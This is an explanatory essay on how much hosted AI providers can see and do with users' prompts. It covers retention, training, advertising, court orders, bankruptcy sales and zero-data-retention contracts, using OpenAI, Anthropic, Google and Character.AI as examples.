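# Protecting AI users from the AI provider

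## What an AI provider can see, and which provider the user might fear

Most people who use a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, type into an app or web page that sends their text to a data centre, where a company's machines compute the answer. That company is the provider, and often it also trained the model. OpenAI said in September 2026 that ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users (Tronco, *ChatGPT now lets you lock private chats with a PIN*, 2026). With every request, the provider receives a prompt, which is everything sent to the model: the question, any attached files, the earlier messages in the conversation and any standing instructions.

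Ordinary computer security protects both the user and the provider from outsiders. Protecting users from the provider itself is harder, because the provider needs the user's text to do its job. Even a provider that behaves well today may later have new owners, rely on other sources of income or have to obey a court order.

### The path of a request

A request starts on the user's device as plaintext, or readable data. The app may add to what the user typed. Under its *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), Google may collect page content from the browser and data from connected apps. In the mobile apps, it may also collect contacts, call logs and message logs.

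The device then encrypts the request with TLS, the protocol behind secure web addresses, and sends it over the internet to the provider's front end, where a server decrypts it and passes the text on. That server may belong to a contractor. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, when customers use its American or European regional addresses, the network company Cloudflare decrypts their requests inside the chosen region. Apple's introduction to *Private Cloud Compute*, a system meant to avoid the weaknesses of conventional cloud services, warns that such a front-end machine could record thousands of requests while staff are tracing a fault.

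Next the prompt reaches the servers that hold the model. *Ask in the Crowd* (2026) points out that it arrives there verbatim, since inference (running the trained model on the prompt) is arithmetic on the words themselves. To make repeated prompts cheaper, OpenAI may store the model's intermediate calculations, encrypted, on the same machines for up to 24 hours.

Safety software processes the same text. *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes the classifiers used by Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. These classifiers are also Claude models, each prompted or trained to detect one kind of rule-breaking, and several can run at once during a conversation. To catch misuse that shows only across many requests, Anthropic also summarises interactions and analyses the summaries account by account. A summary of what the user wrote may therefore exist alongside the original.

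Many businesses reach a model through an API, an interface that lets their own software send it requests. By default, OpenAI records API prompts and answers, along with the classifiers' outputs, in abuse-monitoring logs. It keeps these logs for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or the company needs them to protect its services or other people. Some API features also store content until the customer deletes it. Approved customers can have their content left out of the monitoring logs under a zero data retention contract, with some exceptions.

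People read some of this material. OpenAI says on its help page about consumer services that authorised staff and contractors may open a user's content for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to give support or troubleshoot, to handle legal matters and, unless the user has opted out, to improve its models. Google has human reviewers look at a subset of Gemini chats, and disconnects the chats from the user's account before sending them to outside contractors, though the text may well still name the user. If the user turns off the "Keep activity" setting and sends no feedback, Google's reviewers don't use future chats to improve its products, but they may still see chats to protect Google, its users and the public. Both companies ask users not to enter anything they would not want a reviewer to see.

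Finally, what a user sends may end up in the training set. OpenAI may train on consumer chats, depending on the user's settings. Since March 2023, it has not trained on API data unless the customer has opted in. Anthropic uses consumer chats to improve Claude when the user allows it, but according to its help page *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude*, it may still use conversations flagged by its classifiers to improve its internal safety models. Deleting a chat afterwards may not undo any of this. *Ask in the Crowd* cites earlier work in which models memorised what users had sent them.

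### Why encryption does not hide the prompt

Providers commonly offer encryption in transit and at rest, which protects users from third parties. Encryption in transit covers data travelling from the device to the front end, so a person listening in on a café's wireless network gets only scrambled data. Encryption at rest covers stored copies, so someone who steals a disk cannot read it. The provider can normally still read the data because it holds the keys in both cases. It needs them to read the request on arrival and display the chat history later.

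Encryption in use, which protects data while a processor is computing on it, would shut the provider out. Ordinary servers lack it. One way to provide it is a trusted execution environment, a protected area of a processor that is meant to keep even the machine's operator out. Another is to compute on data that stays encrypted throughout.

Messaging apps such as Signal and WhatsApp already prevent their own operators from reading messages, so users might ask why a chatbot cannot do the same. *How To Think About End-To-End Encryption and AI* (Knodel, Fábrega and colleagues, 2024) explains how this works in messaging. The sender's device encrypts a message and sends it to the platform, which forwards it to the recipient's device. That device decrypts the message with a secret key that never leaves it. The platform must be unable to learn anything about the message's content, even its first letter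 or whether it contains a given word. A data breach, a government demand or a prying employee at the platform therefore exposes no message text.

All of this depends on the platform only carrying messages. With a chatbot, the recipient is the model and the provider runs the model, so encrypting a message all the way to its recipient means encrypting it to the provider. Apple's engineers point out that end-to-end encryption gives privacy largely by preventing the service from computing on users' data, but that a hosted model has to compute on that data to be useful.

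Knodel and colleagues study AI assistants inside encrypted messaging apps. They conclude that an assistant may be compatible with end-to-end encryption if the processing happens on the user's own device wherever possible. When it happens elsewhere, third parties must be unable to see or use the content without breaking encryption, and the content must be used only to fulfill that user's requests. They consider training a shared model on encrypted messages incompatible with end-to-end encryption. Someone who writes directly to a chatbot was never promised a messaging app's secrecy, but the technical obstacle is the same.

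### What a provider can do with a prompt

A provider that has the plaintext can read it, store it, use it for its own purposes, disclose it to others, or alter the answer it sends back. It can do some of these things without doing the others. For example, it can read a prompt for a fraction of a second without storing it, or store a log for a month that nobody opens.

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) allows the company to use personal data, including prompts, for more than training. OpenAI may use the data to develop new features, conduct research and, for people on its Free and Go plans, personalise the advertisements they see, subject to their settings. It states that it does not share conversations with advertisers. The policy does permit disclosure to vendors, affiliates and the other side in a merger or bankruptcy. OpenAI may also disclose data to authorities or other third parties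 if, among other grounds, it determines "in our sole discretion" that someone has violated its terms. The policy does not govern API content, which falls under each customer's own agreement.

Altering the answer is a problem of integrity rather than confidentiality. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) separates confidentiality, which is about who can see the data, from integrity, which is about whether the output came from running the stated program on the stated input. A provider could compute the answer faithfully but secretly keep a copy of the prompt, or delete the prompt at once but secretly substitute a cheaper model. Some intervention is open policy. For example, when a classifier suggests that a user is trying to produce spam or malware, Anthropic can add instructions that steer Claude's response. The protections in the following sections address the first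 four acts, not the integrity of answers.

### Which provider the user fears

Security researchers describe an opponent by what it is willing to do. The mildest opponent in common use is the honest-but-curious provider, which runs the agreed procedure correctly but tries to learn what it can from the data it handles. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* (2026), a proposal for hiding prompts from cloud providers, adopts this assumption and gives an economic reason for it: the provider's business depends on customers' trust, which detected tampering would destroy. The argument is sound as far as it goes, but commercial self-interest restrains a company only from conduct that customers might discover, and customers cannot see who opens a log file. Incentives can also change. Knodel and colleagues observe that technology companies that once profited from being seen as protectors of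 private messages now have reason to look for data to feed AI features.

A malicious provider departs from the procedure whenever that suits it. It may keep logs after promising not to, or run different software from what it published. *Your Inference Request Will Become a Black Box* leaves malicious providers out of scope, so its guarantees should not be read as covering them.

The danger may also come from a rogue employee who breaks the company's rules, using access granted for legitimate work. Apple's engineers note that administrators of cloud services can generally obtain highly privileged access during an outage, and that it is exceptionally difficult to set enforceable limits on that access while it is in use. Ransomware gangs try to steal administrators' credentials to get this access, and an intruder who succeeds can see what a rogue employee could. OpenAI says that it restricts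 access to those who need it and logs every instance. This deters staff from misusing their access and helps to catch those who do, but people with access can still read the text.

A compelled provider may be well-meaning but hands over data because a court or government orders it to. OpenAI's *Government User Data Request Policy* (2026) requires a warrant or its equivalent before the company gives the content of chats to American authorities, while a subpoena can be enough for other account information. Authorities can also ask OpenAI to preserve a user's data for 90 days, and then for 90 more, while they seek the legal papers. In an emergency involving danger of death or serious injury, OpenAI may disclose data without those papers. The policy covers only requests from governments, not from parties to private lawsuits.

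The last provider a user might fear is the same company later on, under new incentives or new owners. Such a company could treat the user's data differently without breaking a promise. OpenAI's privacy policy already allows it to transfer personal data to a successor "along with other assets", and companies have changed how they treat data they already held.

A lawyer might paste a draft settlement offer into a hosted model and ask for a tighter version. The draft names the client and gives the highest sum the client would pay. If the lawyer worries that an otherwise law-abiding provider will train on the draft, a contract that forbids training and storage gives substantial protection, because such a provider keeps its agreements. Replacing the name and the figure with placeholders removes much of what the provider could still learn while processing the draft.

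If the user fears a warrant, a confidentiality clause is not enough, because it cannot override a valid order. The outcome depends on whether the provider still has a readable copy of the user's data when the order arrives. Deleting the data quickly helps, unless a preservation request comes first. It also helps against a future owner of the provider, who inherits only what is still stored, and it leaves a rogue employee less to find.

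Only the placeholders are dependable against a malicious provider, because a company that lies about its logs will also lie about deleting them. The lawyer would need either a protection that their own computer can check before sending the draft, or a model that runs on that computer.

### Locked Chats

People also mistake protection against one party for protection against another. On 20 October 2026, OpenAI began to release Locked Chats, a feature that removes chosen ChatGPT conversations from the ordinary history and search and puts them behind a four-digit PIN. OpenAI presents it as useful for people who share a screen or device. It works for that purpose, since a relative or colleague who picks up the unlocked phone cannot open the conversation.

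Locking a chat in ChatGPT does not reduce OpenAI's own access to it. OpenAI states in *Using locked chats in ChatGPT* that locking does not add end-to-end encryption or create a separate encrypted vault. Locking changes neither the chat's retention period nor the user's model-improvement setting, so a locked chat may still be used for training if that setting is on. It also does not override legal obligations. Employers can still see locked chats too. Workspace administrators cannot reset a user's PIN, but Tronco reports that in Enterprise and Edu workspaces, locked chats remain in the conversation logs available through OpenAI's compliance tools.

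The PIN on locked chats does not stop OpenAI from accessing them, though a careful user could be misled into thinking it does. Resetting a forgotten PIN permanently erases every locked chat, and OpenAI's support staff cannot recover them. Losing the only key to an encrypted file has the same effect, but these chats are lost because the reset deletes them.

ChatGPT's Temporary Chat keeps a conversation out of the user's chat history and out of training, although OpenAI may hold a copy for up to 30 days for safety purposes.

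### Four questions for any protection

Four questions help to show which provider a given measure guards against, and for how long.

1. What can the provider still see? A measure may hide the words of a prompt and leave the account, the network address, the time and the length of the request in view. For some users, the fact that they asked is itself the secret.

2. Who can reverse the protection? A company can withdraw some protections simply by announcing a change. Google, for example, states that it does not use Gemini chats to show advertisements and that it will tell users clearly if this changes. Other protections fail only if several independent parties act together, or if someone breaks the encryption.

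3. Would the user find out? Apple's engineers write that outsiders generally have no way to verify a cloud service's promise not to log, and that a software update could start recording sensitive data by accident without any researcher noticing. Legal demands can be just as invisible. OpenAI's policy is to notify a user before giving data to a government, but the law sometimes forbids it to do so.

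4. Does the protection cover data already sent? Many privacy settings act only on future chats. OpenAI removes deleted conversations within 30 days, except those it must keep for security or legal reasons and those it has already stripped of identifying details and separated from the account. At Google, a Gemini chat that a human reviewer has seen stays on file for up to three years, even if the user deletes it the next day.

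## How a provider's treatment of user data changes over time

A provider's privacy terms describe what it does with user data today, and they usually let it change those terms later. Even if the terms were honest when written, what happens to the data can change. Since mid-2025, Anthropic and Google have extended how long they keep some chats, OpenAI has started selling advertising, and American courts have ordered OpenAI to keep and hand over conversations. Character.AI, which runs companion chatbots, went bankrupt while it held its users' messages.

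### Why a sincere promise can fail

Economists call a plan time-inconsistent if the best plan to announce at the start is no longer the best one to follow later, even though nothing unforeseen has happened. Finn Kydland and Edward Prescott set out the idea in their paper on government policy, *Rules Rather than Discretion* (1977), with patents as one example. A government promises inventors a monopoly to encourage inventions. Once an invention exists, the public would gain if everyone could copy it, so the government has a reason to withdraw the protection it sincerely offered. Inventors who expect this invest less.

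A user of a hosted model is in much the same position as the inventor. A young AI company has few customers and little of their data, so it gives up almost nothing by promising not to exploit the data, and the promise brings in users. Over time, the company accumulates more data, and leaving becomes harder because the model draws on earlier chats, colleagues share a workspace, and users have connected their email and calendars. *Coordination and Lock-In* (2007), Joseph Farrell and Paul Klemperer's review of the economics of such lock-in, describes a common pattern in which firms offer bargains to win customers and charge them more once they cannot easily leave. A free service can take more data from its users instead of charging them more money.

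An example with invented figures shows how breaking a promise about user data can become profitable over time. Suppose that a company will earn $240 from each user who stays for the next two years, and that it could make $2 from each month of a user's stored chats by using them for a purpose it had promised to avoid. New users can easily switch to another provider, so 60 per cent of them would leave over a breach. That share halves with every year of use. After *t* years, breaking the promise would gain the company 24*t* dollars per user and lose it 240 × 0.6 × (½)^*t* dollars per user from departures.

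| Years of use | Value of stored chats | Share who would leave | Custom lost per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $0 | 60% | $144 |
| 1 | $24 | 30% | $72 |
| 2 | $48 | 15% | $36 |
| 3 | $72 | 7.5% | $18 |

After about 21 months, the provider would make more money by breaking its promise about user data than by keeping it. This can happen even if its managers are as honest as they were at the start.

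If the company instead erases every chat after a month, the stored chats are never worth more than $2, while a breach would cost it $18 even after three years. But it could still rewrite its terms for future chats. With 92.5 per cent of users staying, two more years of their chats would bring in about $44 for each person who was a user before the change. Deletion therefore protects the chats users have already sent, but to protect later ones they need to hear about the change in time to leave.

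The example leaves out reputation, which is the best reason to expect a company to keep its promises. A company that still hopes to win millions of new customers, or that sells to businesses whose lawyers read the terms, would lose much more than its current users' business by breaking them. Reputation is a weaker restraint when growth slows, when money runs out, or when users are unlikely to find out. With a one-in-ten chance of discovery, the expected loss after one year falls from $72 to about $7, well below the $24 gain.

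Kydland and Prescott concluded that a government can do better by binding itself to a rule than by choosing the best action each time. The same holds for an AI provider, because customers will trust it with more data if it cannot break its promises. An ordinary privacy policy binds a company only until the company replaces it.

### Training on chats and keeping them longer

Until August 2025, Anthropic did not train its models on consumers' chats, and heise online's *Opt-out required* noted that this had set it apart from its competitors. Anthropic's *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy* (2025) changed this by requiring people on the Free, Pro and Max plans to decide whether the company could train on their chats and coding sessions. Anthropic would keep the data for five years if they agreed, and for the existing 30 days if they refused. Business customers have separate terms, including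 a 30-day rule covered in the next section.

Anthropic said it made the change because the data would make future models better at coding, analysis and reasoning, and would make its systems for detecting harmful content more accurate and less likely to flag harmless conversations. It first set the new policy to take effect on 28 September, then moved the date to 8 October (Anthropic, *Updates to our Privacy Policy*, 2026). After that, users could not keep using Claude without making a choice.

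Anthropic's new terms did not cover old chats unless the user resumed them, and the company said it would leave deleted conversations out of future training. Users were notified and could refuse. However, The Verge reported in *Anthropic will start training its AI models on chat transcripts* (2025) that the training switch in the pop-up was already on, so a user who clicked "Accept" without looking agreed to both training and five-year data retention. Someone who had picked Claude because it did not train on chats could keep that protection only by noticing the switch and turning it off.

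Until November 2026, Gemini's "Keep activity" setting controlled both the user's chat history and Google's use of the chats to improve its models. TechRadar's *Gemini warned me humans might review my chats* describes switching the setting off to keep reviewers out, then discovering that the chat history was lost too. Google is now splitting the setting in two, so that people can keep their history and still refuse training.

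Reports differ on the defaults for Gemini's two new settings. McNeal (2026) wrote in *Google now lets Gemini users opt out of AI training* that both start switched off. Сизов (2026) wrote in a Ukrainian news report, *Google зберігатиме чати Gemini протягом 2 місяців, замість 72 годин*, that this applies only to people who had already turned "Keep activity" off, while everyone else's history stays on and they can decide about training separately. Сизов's account is more plausible, because McNeal's would mean that Google was switching off saved history for people who had chosen to have it.

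With the same update, Google began keeping chats longer for people who choose not to keep a history. It previously kept them for 72 hours. Dellinger (2026), in *Google to Keep AI Chat Logs for Two Months*, found that the company had changed the figure in its Privacy Hub to around two months, about 20 times as long. Сизов reports that the longer period also covers temporary chats, which Google still does not use for training. OpenAI and Anthropic both say they keep equivalent chats for 30 days.

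Google says it made the change because AI systems are getting smarter and it is investing in safety measures to match. When Dellinger asked for its reasons, the company declined to comment and pointed to its blog post. The explanation may well be true, since some misuse is visible only across weeks of requests. But Google had justified the earlier 72-hour period partly by the need to have chats available after a system failure, and such a backup hardly needs two months.

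If a person uses Gemini every day with history off, Google's servers will now hold about sixty days of their chats at any moment, up from about three. Investigators with a warrant, an intruder or a new owner would find many more chats as a result. The longer period applies only to future chats, so a user who dislikes it can avoid it by no longer using Gemini. But someone who turned history off a year ago and hasn't looked at the settings since may never learn that Google now keeps their chats longer.

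Training is especially hard for outsiders to follow. Jennifer King, who studies privacy at Stanford University, told ABC News (*AI chatbots and privacy*, 2026) that once companies use chats for training, outsiders do not know what data the companies remove or how they clean it. In 2025, King and colleagues studied the privacy policies of six American developers and found that all six appeared to train on users' chats by default.

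### Advertising

In May 2024, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said at Harvard University that he thought of advertisements as a "last resort" for the business. ChatGPT began showing ads in February 2026. By the end of August, they were bringing in money at a rate of $1 billion a year, according to OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026). In late October, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* put the number of advertisers to date at more than 100,000, up from the 20,000 that The Information's *OpenAI Expands ChatGPT Ads to 26 More Countries* reported for late August. OpenAI says the ads are available in 89 countries, while The Information says 83.

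OpenAI's case for advertising is that it helps pay for a free service that more than a billion people use each week. Many of them could not afford a subscription, so this is a real benefit. But advertising also gives the company a reason to learn more about its users.

ChatGPT's ad system currently uses less user data than it could. *Free ChatGPT users get ads picked from whatever they just asked about* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes ads on the Free and Go plans as matched to the topic of the current conversation, without using past chats or memories. *OpenAI Details How ChatGPT's LLM Ad Stack Selects And Serves Ads* (Osmundson, 2026) explains that a language model works out what the user is after from several turns of the conversation, and the system then runs an auction among advertisers. OpenAI could extend this matching to older chats without collecting anything new. It has already added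 more tools and partnerships to help advertisers measure what an ad achieves (OpenAI, *Building advertising for the way people use AI*, 2026).

A billion dollars a year is less than a dollar for each weekly ChatGPT user. Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram, took in about $160 billion from advertising in 2024, or nearly $50 for each of the roughly 3.3 billion people who used its apps daily. The businesses differ, and many ChatGPT users see no ads, but the gap gives some idea of how much more OpenAI might earn if it could target ads as closely as Meta does.

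Meta announced in *Improving Your Recommendations on Our Apps With AI at Meta* (2025) that from 16 December 2025 it would use people's conversations with its Meta AI assistant to choose the posts and ads they see. In its example, a person who chats about hiking then gets recommendations for hiking groups and ads for boots. Meta said it would not target ads using conversations about religion, health, politics, sexual orientation or several other sensitive topics. It left the European Union, the United Kingdom and South Korea out of the launch. Users elsewhere can adjust which ads they see, but they can keep their AI chats out of the system only by not using the assistant.

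Google still banned the use of Gemini chats for ads on 26 October 2026, but it may be moving closer to allowing it. On 23 October, Sattelberg (2026) reported in *Google will target ads based on Gmail, Photos data* that an updated privacy policy suggested Google would use Gmail and Photos data to personalise ads. The report links the change to Personal Intelligence, a feature that lets Gemini use a person's other Google apps, but does not make clear whether turning the feature off would prevent the targeting.

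Anthropic took the opposite position in *Claude is a space to think*, a post published on 4 February 2026, which promised that Claude would carry no ads and that advertisers would not influence its answers. The company argued that people tell an assistant more than they would type into a search engine, and that advertising would give the assistant a reason to steer them towards a purchase. A user who mentions sleeping badly, for example, should get help finding the cause. Anthropic earns its money from subscriptions and business contracts, so the promise costs it less than it would cost OpenAI. Anthropic also said that it would explain its reasons if it ever had to revisit the decision. It had not done so as of July 2026, when its summary of that month's policy update repeated that Claude remains free of ads and that Anthropic does not sell users' data.

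### When the provider competes with its customers

Ads and training draw on the chats of millions of people, so any one person's chats add very little. But sometimes a single user's prompts contain something the provider badly wants. AI companies now do their own research in mathematics and biology, and competing researchers often use their models. Two disputes from autumn 2026 show how hard it is for these researchers to tell whether a provider has taken advantage of its position.

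On 8 September, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, the question of whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster had been working on the problem with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at OpenAI's rival Anthropic. In Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026), Buckmaster says OpenAI took up the method after hearing about their unpublished work. He had also used OpenAI's coding tool.

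OpenAI denies having seen the work and says that Buckmaster's prompts to the coding tool in the two months before the result could not have influenced its model. The accusation, as Live Science reported it, is about what OpenAI heard. Word of a promising method can spread through conversations between colleagues, and if the company heard of it that way, the question would be one of academic credit, not misuse of customer data. It would be more serious for users if staff had read the prompts. OpenAI's statement about the model rules out learning from the prompts in training, but only its broader denial covers staff reading them.

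The second dispute concerns Anthropic. In September, the company announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found an enzyme system resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that biologists adapted for editing genes. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, told CNN that this was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (2026) reports that Mestre does not allege deliberate copying and thinks it more likely that people guided the agents' search more than Anthropic suggested.

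Anthropic replied, in The New York Times's *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), that it had not trained Claude on user transcripts and that its biology team has no access to them. If both claims are true, the Copenhagen team's chats could not have influenced the announcement by either of the obvious routes. The first claim is broader than one might expect, since Anthropic's consumer terms allow it to train on the chats of users who agree. It would help to know which type of account the team used, whether its settings allowed training, and which model ran the search.

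Similarity alone proves little in either case. Researchers who use the same public databases and read the same papers often reach the same result at about the same time, and a fleet of agents can try a great many approaches. Better evidence would come from dates and records:

- Access logs would show whether anyone at the company opened the customer's prompts, and when.
- Training records would show whether the prompts went into the model. If the company had finished training before the customer sent them, the model cannot have learned from them.
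- The agents' complete transcripts, with every human instruction, would show where the decisive idea entered.
- Internal messages would show when staff chose the approach and what they had heard by then.
- The researchers' own dated drafts would establish what they knew and when they shared it.

The case for independent discovery would be much stronger if a model that predates the customer's prompts found the same result when given the same instructions. Customers can also run statistical tests for whether a model has trained on their data, but these tests have serious limits.

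When a provider is accused of misusing user data, almost all of the useful records belong to the provider itself. Only people who already trust the provider will believe a denial based on those records, so an independent examiner would have to see the originals. A provider that deletes prompts quickly protects its customers, but it may also delete evidence for or against itself. It can avoid most of this problem by keeping a log of who opened which prompts, without the prompts' contents.

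### Court orders

In December 2023, The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement. The newspaper's lawyers wanted to see how often ChatGPT reproduced its articles, and they worried that users who had obtained articles this way would delete the evidence. On 13 May 2025, Ona Wang, a federal magistrate judge in Manhattan, ordered OpenAI to keep all the output logs it would otherwise delete, including those of conversations that users had asked it to erase.

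OpenAI called the demand an overreach and tried unsuccessfully to have the order overturned. In *How we're responding to The New York Times' data demands* (2025), it told users that the order affected the Free, Plus, Pro and Team plans, as well as API customers without a zero data retention contract. OpenAI moved the data to a separate system that only a small legal and security team could access. The order did not affect Enterprise and Edu customers. It also did not affect API customers with zero data retention, because OpenAI had no stored copies of their conversations to preserve.

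OpenAI's duty to keep new chats ended on 26 September 2025, after the two sides reached an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI went back to deleting conversations within 30 days, but it kept the data it had set aside from April to September. For more than four months, people who pressed "delete" had removed a chat from their own view while OpenAI kept a copy. This happened because a judge could suspend OpenAI's promise to delete chats, not because the company had changed its mind.

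In November 2025, Judge Wang issued a second order in the lawsuit, telling OpenAI to give the plaintiffs a random sample of 20 million consumer chats after removing identifying details. The sample ran from December 2022 to November 2024, so it drew on conversations that OpenAI had kept under its ordinary practices. OpenAI objected that more than 99.99 per cent of the chats were unrelated to the case. In *Fighting the New York Times' invasion of user privacy* (2025), it compared the demand to a search through the private conversations of millions of uninvolved people. The newspaper replied that no user's privacy was at risk, because OpenAI would remove the identifying details and a protective order would limit who could see the chats.

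District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order on 5 January 2026. He found that the magistrate judge had properly weighed users' privacy. He also distinguished the chats from secretly recorded telephone calls, because users had chosen to send their chats to OpenAI. The safeguards reduce the risk but cannot remove it, because software that strips out names and addresses can easily miss a description of a small town's only paediatrician and that doctor's divorce.

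Users can also end up in court themselves. In American law, attorney–client privilege generally protects confidential communications between clients and their lawyers from disclosure, and the work-product doctrine protects material that people prepare for a lawsuit. On 10 February 2026, two federal courts reached opposite results on whether such protections extend to AI chats.

In *United States v. Heppner*, a businessman facing fraud charges in New York had used Claude to work through possible defences and later gave the results to his lawyers. Agents found the documents when they searched his home, and Judge Jed Rakoff ruled that prosecutors could use them. He reasoned that Claude is not a lawyer and that the defendant could not reasonably expect confidentiality when Anthropic's privacy policy let the company collect prompts, train on them and disclose them to the authorities. He also found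 that the work-product doctrine did not protect the documents, because the defendant had acted on his own initiative. He left open whether the outcome would differ if a lawyer had directed the defendant to use Claude.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, a woman in Michigan was suing her former employer without a lawyer, and the employer demanded records of her ChatGPT use. Magistrate Judge Anthony Patti refused to order her to hand them over. He treated the records as her own preparation for the case, which the work-product doctrine protects. A person loses that protection by disclosing material to an opponent or in a way likely to reach one, but Patti regarded ChatGPT as a tool, so using it did not count as disclosing anything to another person.

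Neither ruling binds other courts, and they are partly compatible, since one litigant had lawyers and the other was doing a lawyer's work for herself. If a court follows *Heppner* in reading the privacy policy to decide whether a conversation was confidential, a company that gives itself broader rights to use chats may weaken its users' position in disputes that don't involve the company. This could happen even if the company never uses those rights.

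### When the provider goes bankrupt

A failing company has little future business to lose, so the main restraint in the numerical example disappears. Its managers must also try to raise money for its creditors, and its user database may be one of the few things they can still sell.

American law has dealt with the sale of customer data in bankruptcy since the online toy shop Toysmart failed in 2000. Toysmart had promised never to share its customers' details, then offered them for sale. The Federal Trade Commission, the American consumer-protection agency, sued to stop it, and a Disney subsidiary that owned most of the shop paid $50,000 to have the list destroyed. In 2005, Congress added a rule to the Bankruptcy Code for companies whose privacy policy, on the day they file for bankruptcy, forbids the transfer of personal information to outsiders. Such a company can sell that information only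 if the sale is consistent with the policy or a court approves it. Before approving a sale, the court must hear from a consumer privacy ombudsman, an independent person who advises on the harm to customers and on possible alternatives, and must find that no one has shown the sale would break other laws.

The rule has gaps that matter for AI chats. Many policies, including OpenAI's, already allow a transfer to a successor, so a sale on those terms would be consistent with the policy and would not require an ombudsman. The test applies to the policy in force on the day of the filing, so a company could weaken its promise beforehand, although consumer-protection authorities might then accuse it of deception. The Code's definition of personal information centres on names, addresses, account numbers and other details that identify or help to contact someone, so it fits a customer list better than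 years of personal conversations.

The genetic-testing company 23andMe filed for bankruptcy in March 2025, when it held the data of about 15 million customers. Its privacy statement had warned that it might transfer personal information in a bankruptcy, but it still accepted a privacy ombudsman under pressure from state governments. In June, 27 states and the District of Columbia sued, arguing that it could not sell genetic data without each customer's express consent.

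TTAM Research Institute, a non-profit led by 23andMe's co-founder Anne Wojcicki, won the bidding with an offer of $305 million, or roughly $20 per customer for the business and its data. TTAM committed to keeping the existing privacy policies, honouring deletion requests and notifying customers before the sale closed. The court approved the sale on 27 June over the objections of several states, including California. By then, the company's interim chief executive had told Congress that 1.9 million customers had asked it to delete their data.

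The outcome was milder than many customers had feared, but much of that was luck. A buyer with different plans might have won, and customers whose data remained would then have depended on whatever conditions the court imposed. Customers did have warning and a way to delete their data, but users get these only if the company is still answering requests.

Character.AI, which investors once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on 12 October 2026. It had faced lawsuits over the deaths of underage users. Its main product was conversation with AI companions, so its records hold intimate material from people who may never have thought they were handing over data. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of the chats, according to TechSpot's *42 state attorneys general move to block Character.AI's sale of user chats* (2026).

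An auction went ahead anyway, and in early December a buyer won the platform with a bid of just over $32 million. In *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), the company said that the service would keep running and that user data would move to the new owner, except for accounts and data belonging to people under 18. The sale still needed court approval.

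Leaving minors' data out of the sale removes some of the most sensitive records, if the company knows which users are minors. A teenager who gave a false age when signing up may be counted as an adult. A buyer that keeps the service running has more reason to treat adult users well than one that wants only the archive, because it needs them to stay. Like any other provider, the buyer will have to choose whether to keep its promises, and it will already hold years of stored conversations on its first day.

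## Contracts that limit retention and training

A business that buys access to a hosted model usually gets firmer promises about its data than a person who uses the same model's app. The provider agrees in writing not to train on the business's prompts. It may also agree to zero data retention (ZDR), under which it keeps neither prompts nor answers after processing a request. The provider can still read each prompt while processing it, so these terms limit only what it does afterwards.

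In June 2026, Anthropic refused zero data retention (ZDR) to anyone who wanted to use its strongest models. Less than three months later, it offered ZDR again to some of those customers.

### How the clauses work

OpenAI lets approved customers keep their prompts and answers out of its 30-day abuse-monitoring logs through either Modified Abuse Monitoring or Zero Data Retention (ZDR). With Modified Abuse Monitoring, customers can still have OpenAI store answers for their software to fetch later. ZDR also turns that storage off, even if the customer's software requests it.

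To get either, a customer applies to OpenAI, accepts additional requirements and takes responsibility for keeping its own users within OpenAI's rules. OpenAI has a reason to be selective, because it cannot check the past requests of a customer with ZDR, but this leaves OpenAI to decide who gets the protection.

Business customers get a separate promise that their content won't be used for training, and they don't have to apply for it. OpenAI promised in its services agreement of May 2025, since replaced, not to use customers' content to "develop or improve the Services" unless they explicitly agreed. Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* (2024), also since replaced, barred the company from training models on content from paid services. OpenAI's wording was broader, since staff can improve a product by studying prompts without training a model on them. Anthropic closed much of that gap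 with a confidentiality clause, which let it use customers' content only to exercise its rights and perform its duties under the contract.

Customers can give up their contractual protection against training. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms* describe a Development Partner Mode that allows Anthropic to train on what a customer submits if the customer switches it on.

ZDR has gaps because some features cannot work without storage. OpenAI's documentation allows the following:

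| What the customer uses | What OpenAI may store despite ZDR |
|---|---|
| Ordinary text request | Encrypted intermediate calculations, for up to 24 hours |
| Answer computed in the background | The answer, for about ten minutes |
| Spoken answer in a chat | The audio, for one hour |
| File store, saved conversations, batch jobs, custom training | The content, until the customer deletes it |
| Image that a classifier flags as possible child abuse | The image, for manual review |

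A lawyer with a zero data retention (ZDR) contract could still leave a draft settlement offer on OpenAI's servers. If the lawyer's software attaches the draft to a request, OpenAI does not keep it afterwards, but if the software first uploads it to OpenAI's file store, it stays there until someone deletes it. The contract also doesn't bind other companies, so if the model sends part of the draft to an outside tool, the tool's operator applies its own retention rules.

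The exception for child abuse images exists because American law requires providers to report such material when they find it. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) confirms that the exception applies to customers with zero data retention. The exception is narrow, but a classifier flagging an image as suspected abuse is enough to trigger it. If a children's hospital submits clinical photographs, OpenAI could keep an innocent one for an employee to review.

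Legal orders override all these promises. The 2025 preservation order in the New York Times case did not affect zero-data-retention (ZDR) customers because OpenAI had none of their data to preserve, but their contracts would not have protected them if the court had ordered OpenAI to start recording their traffic.

### Consumer and business terms

People on consumer plans cannot get zero data retention (ZDR), even if they pay. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* reports that OpenAI's ZDR controls do not apply to its Free, Go, Plus or Pro plans. Anthropic likewise did not change its business terms when it changed its consumer terms in 2025. An employee who pastes a company document into a personal account therefore puts it under the consumer terms, whatever the employer has negotiated.

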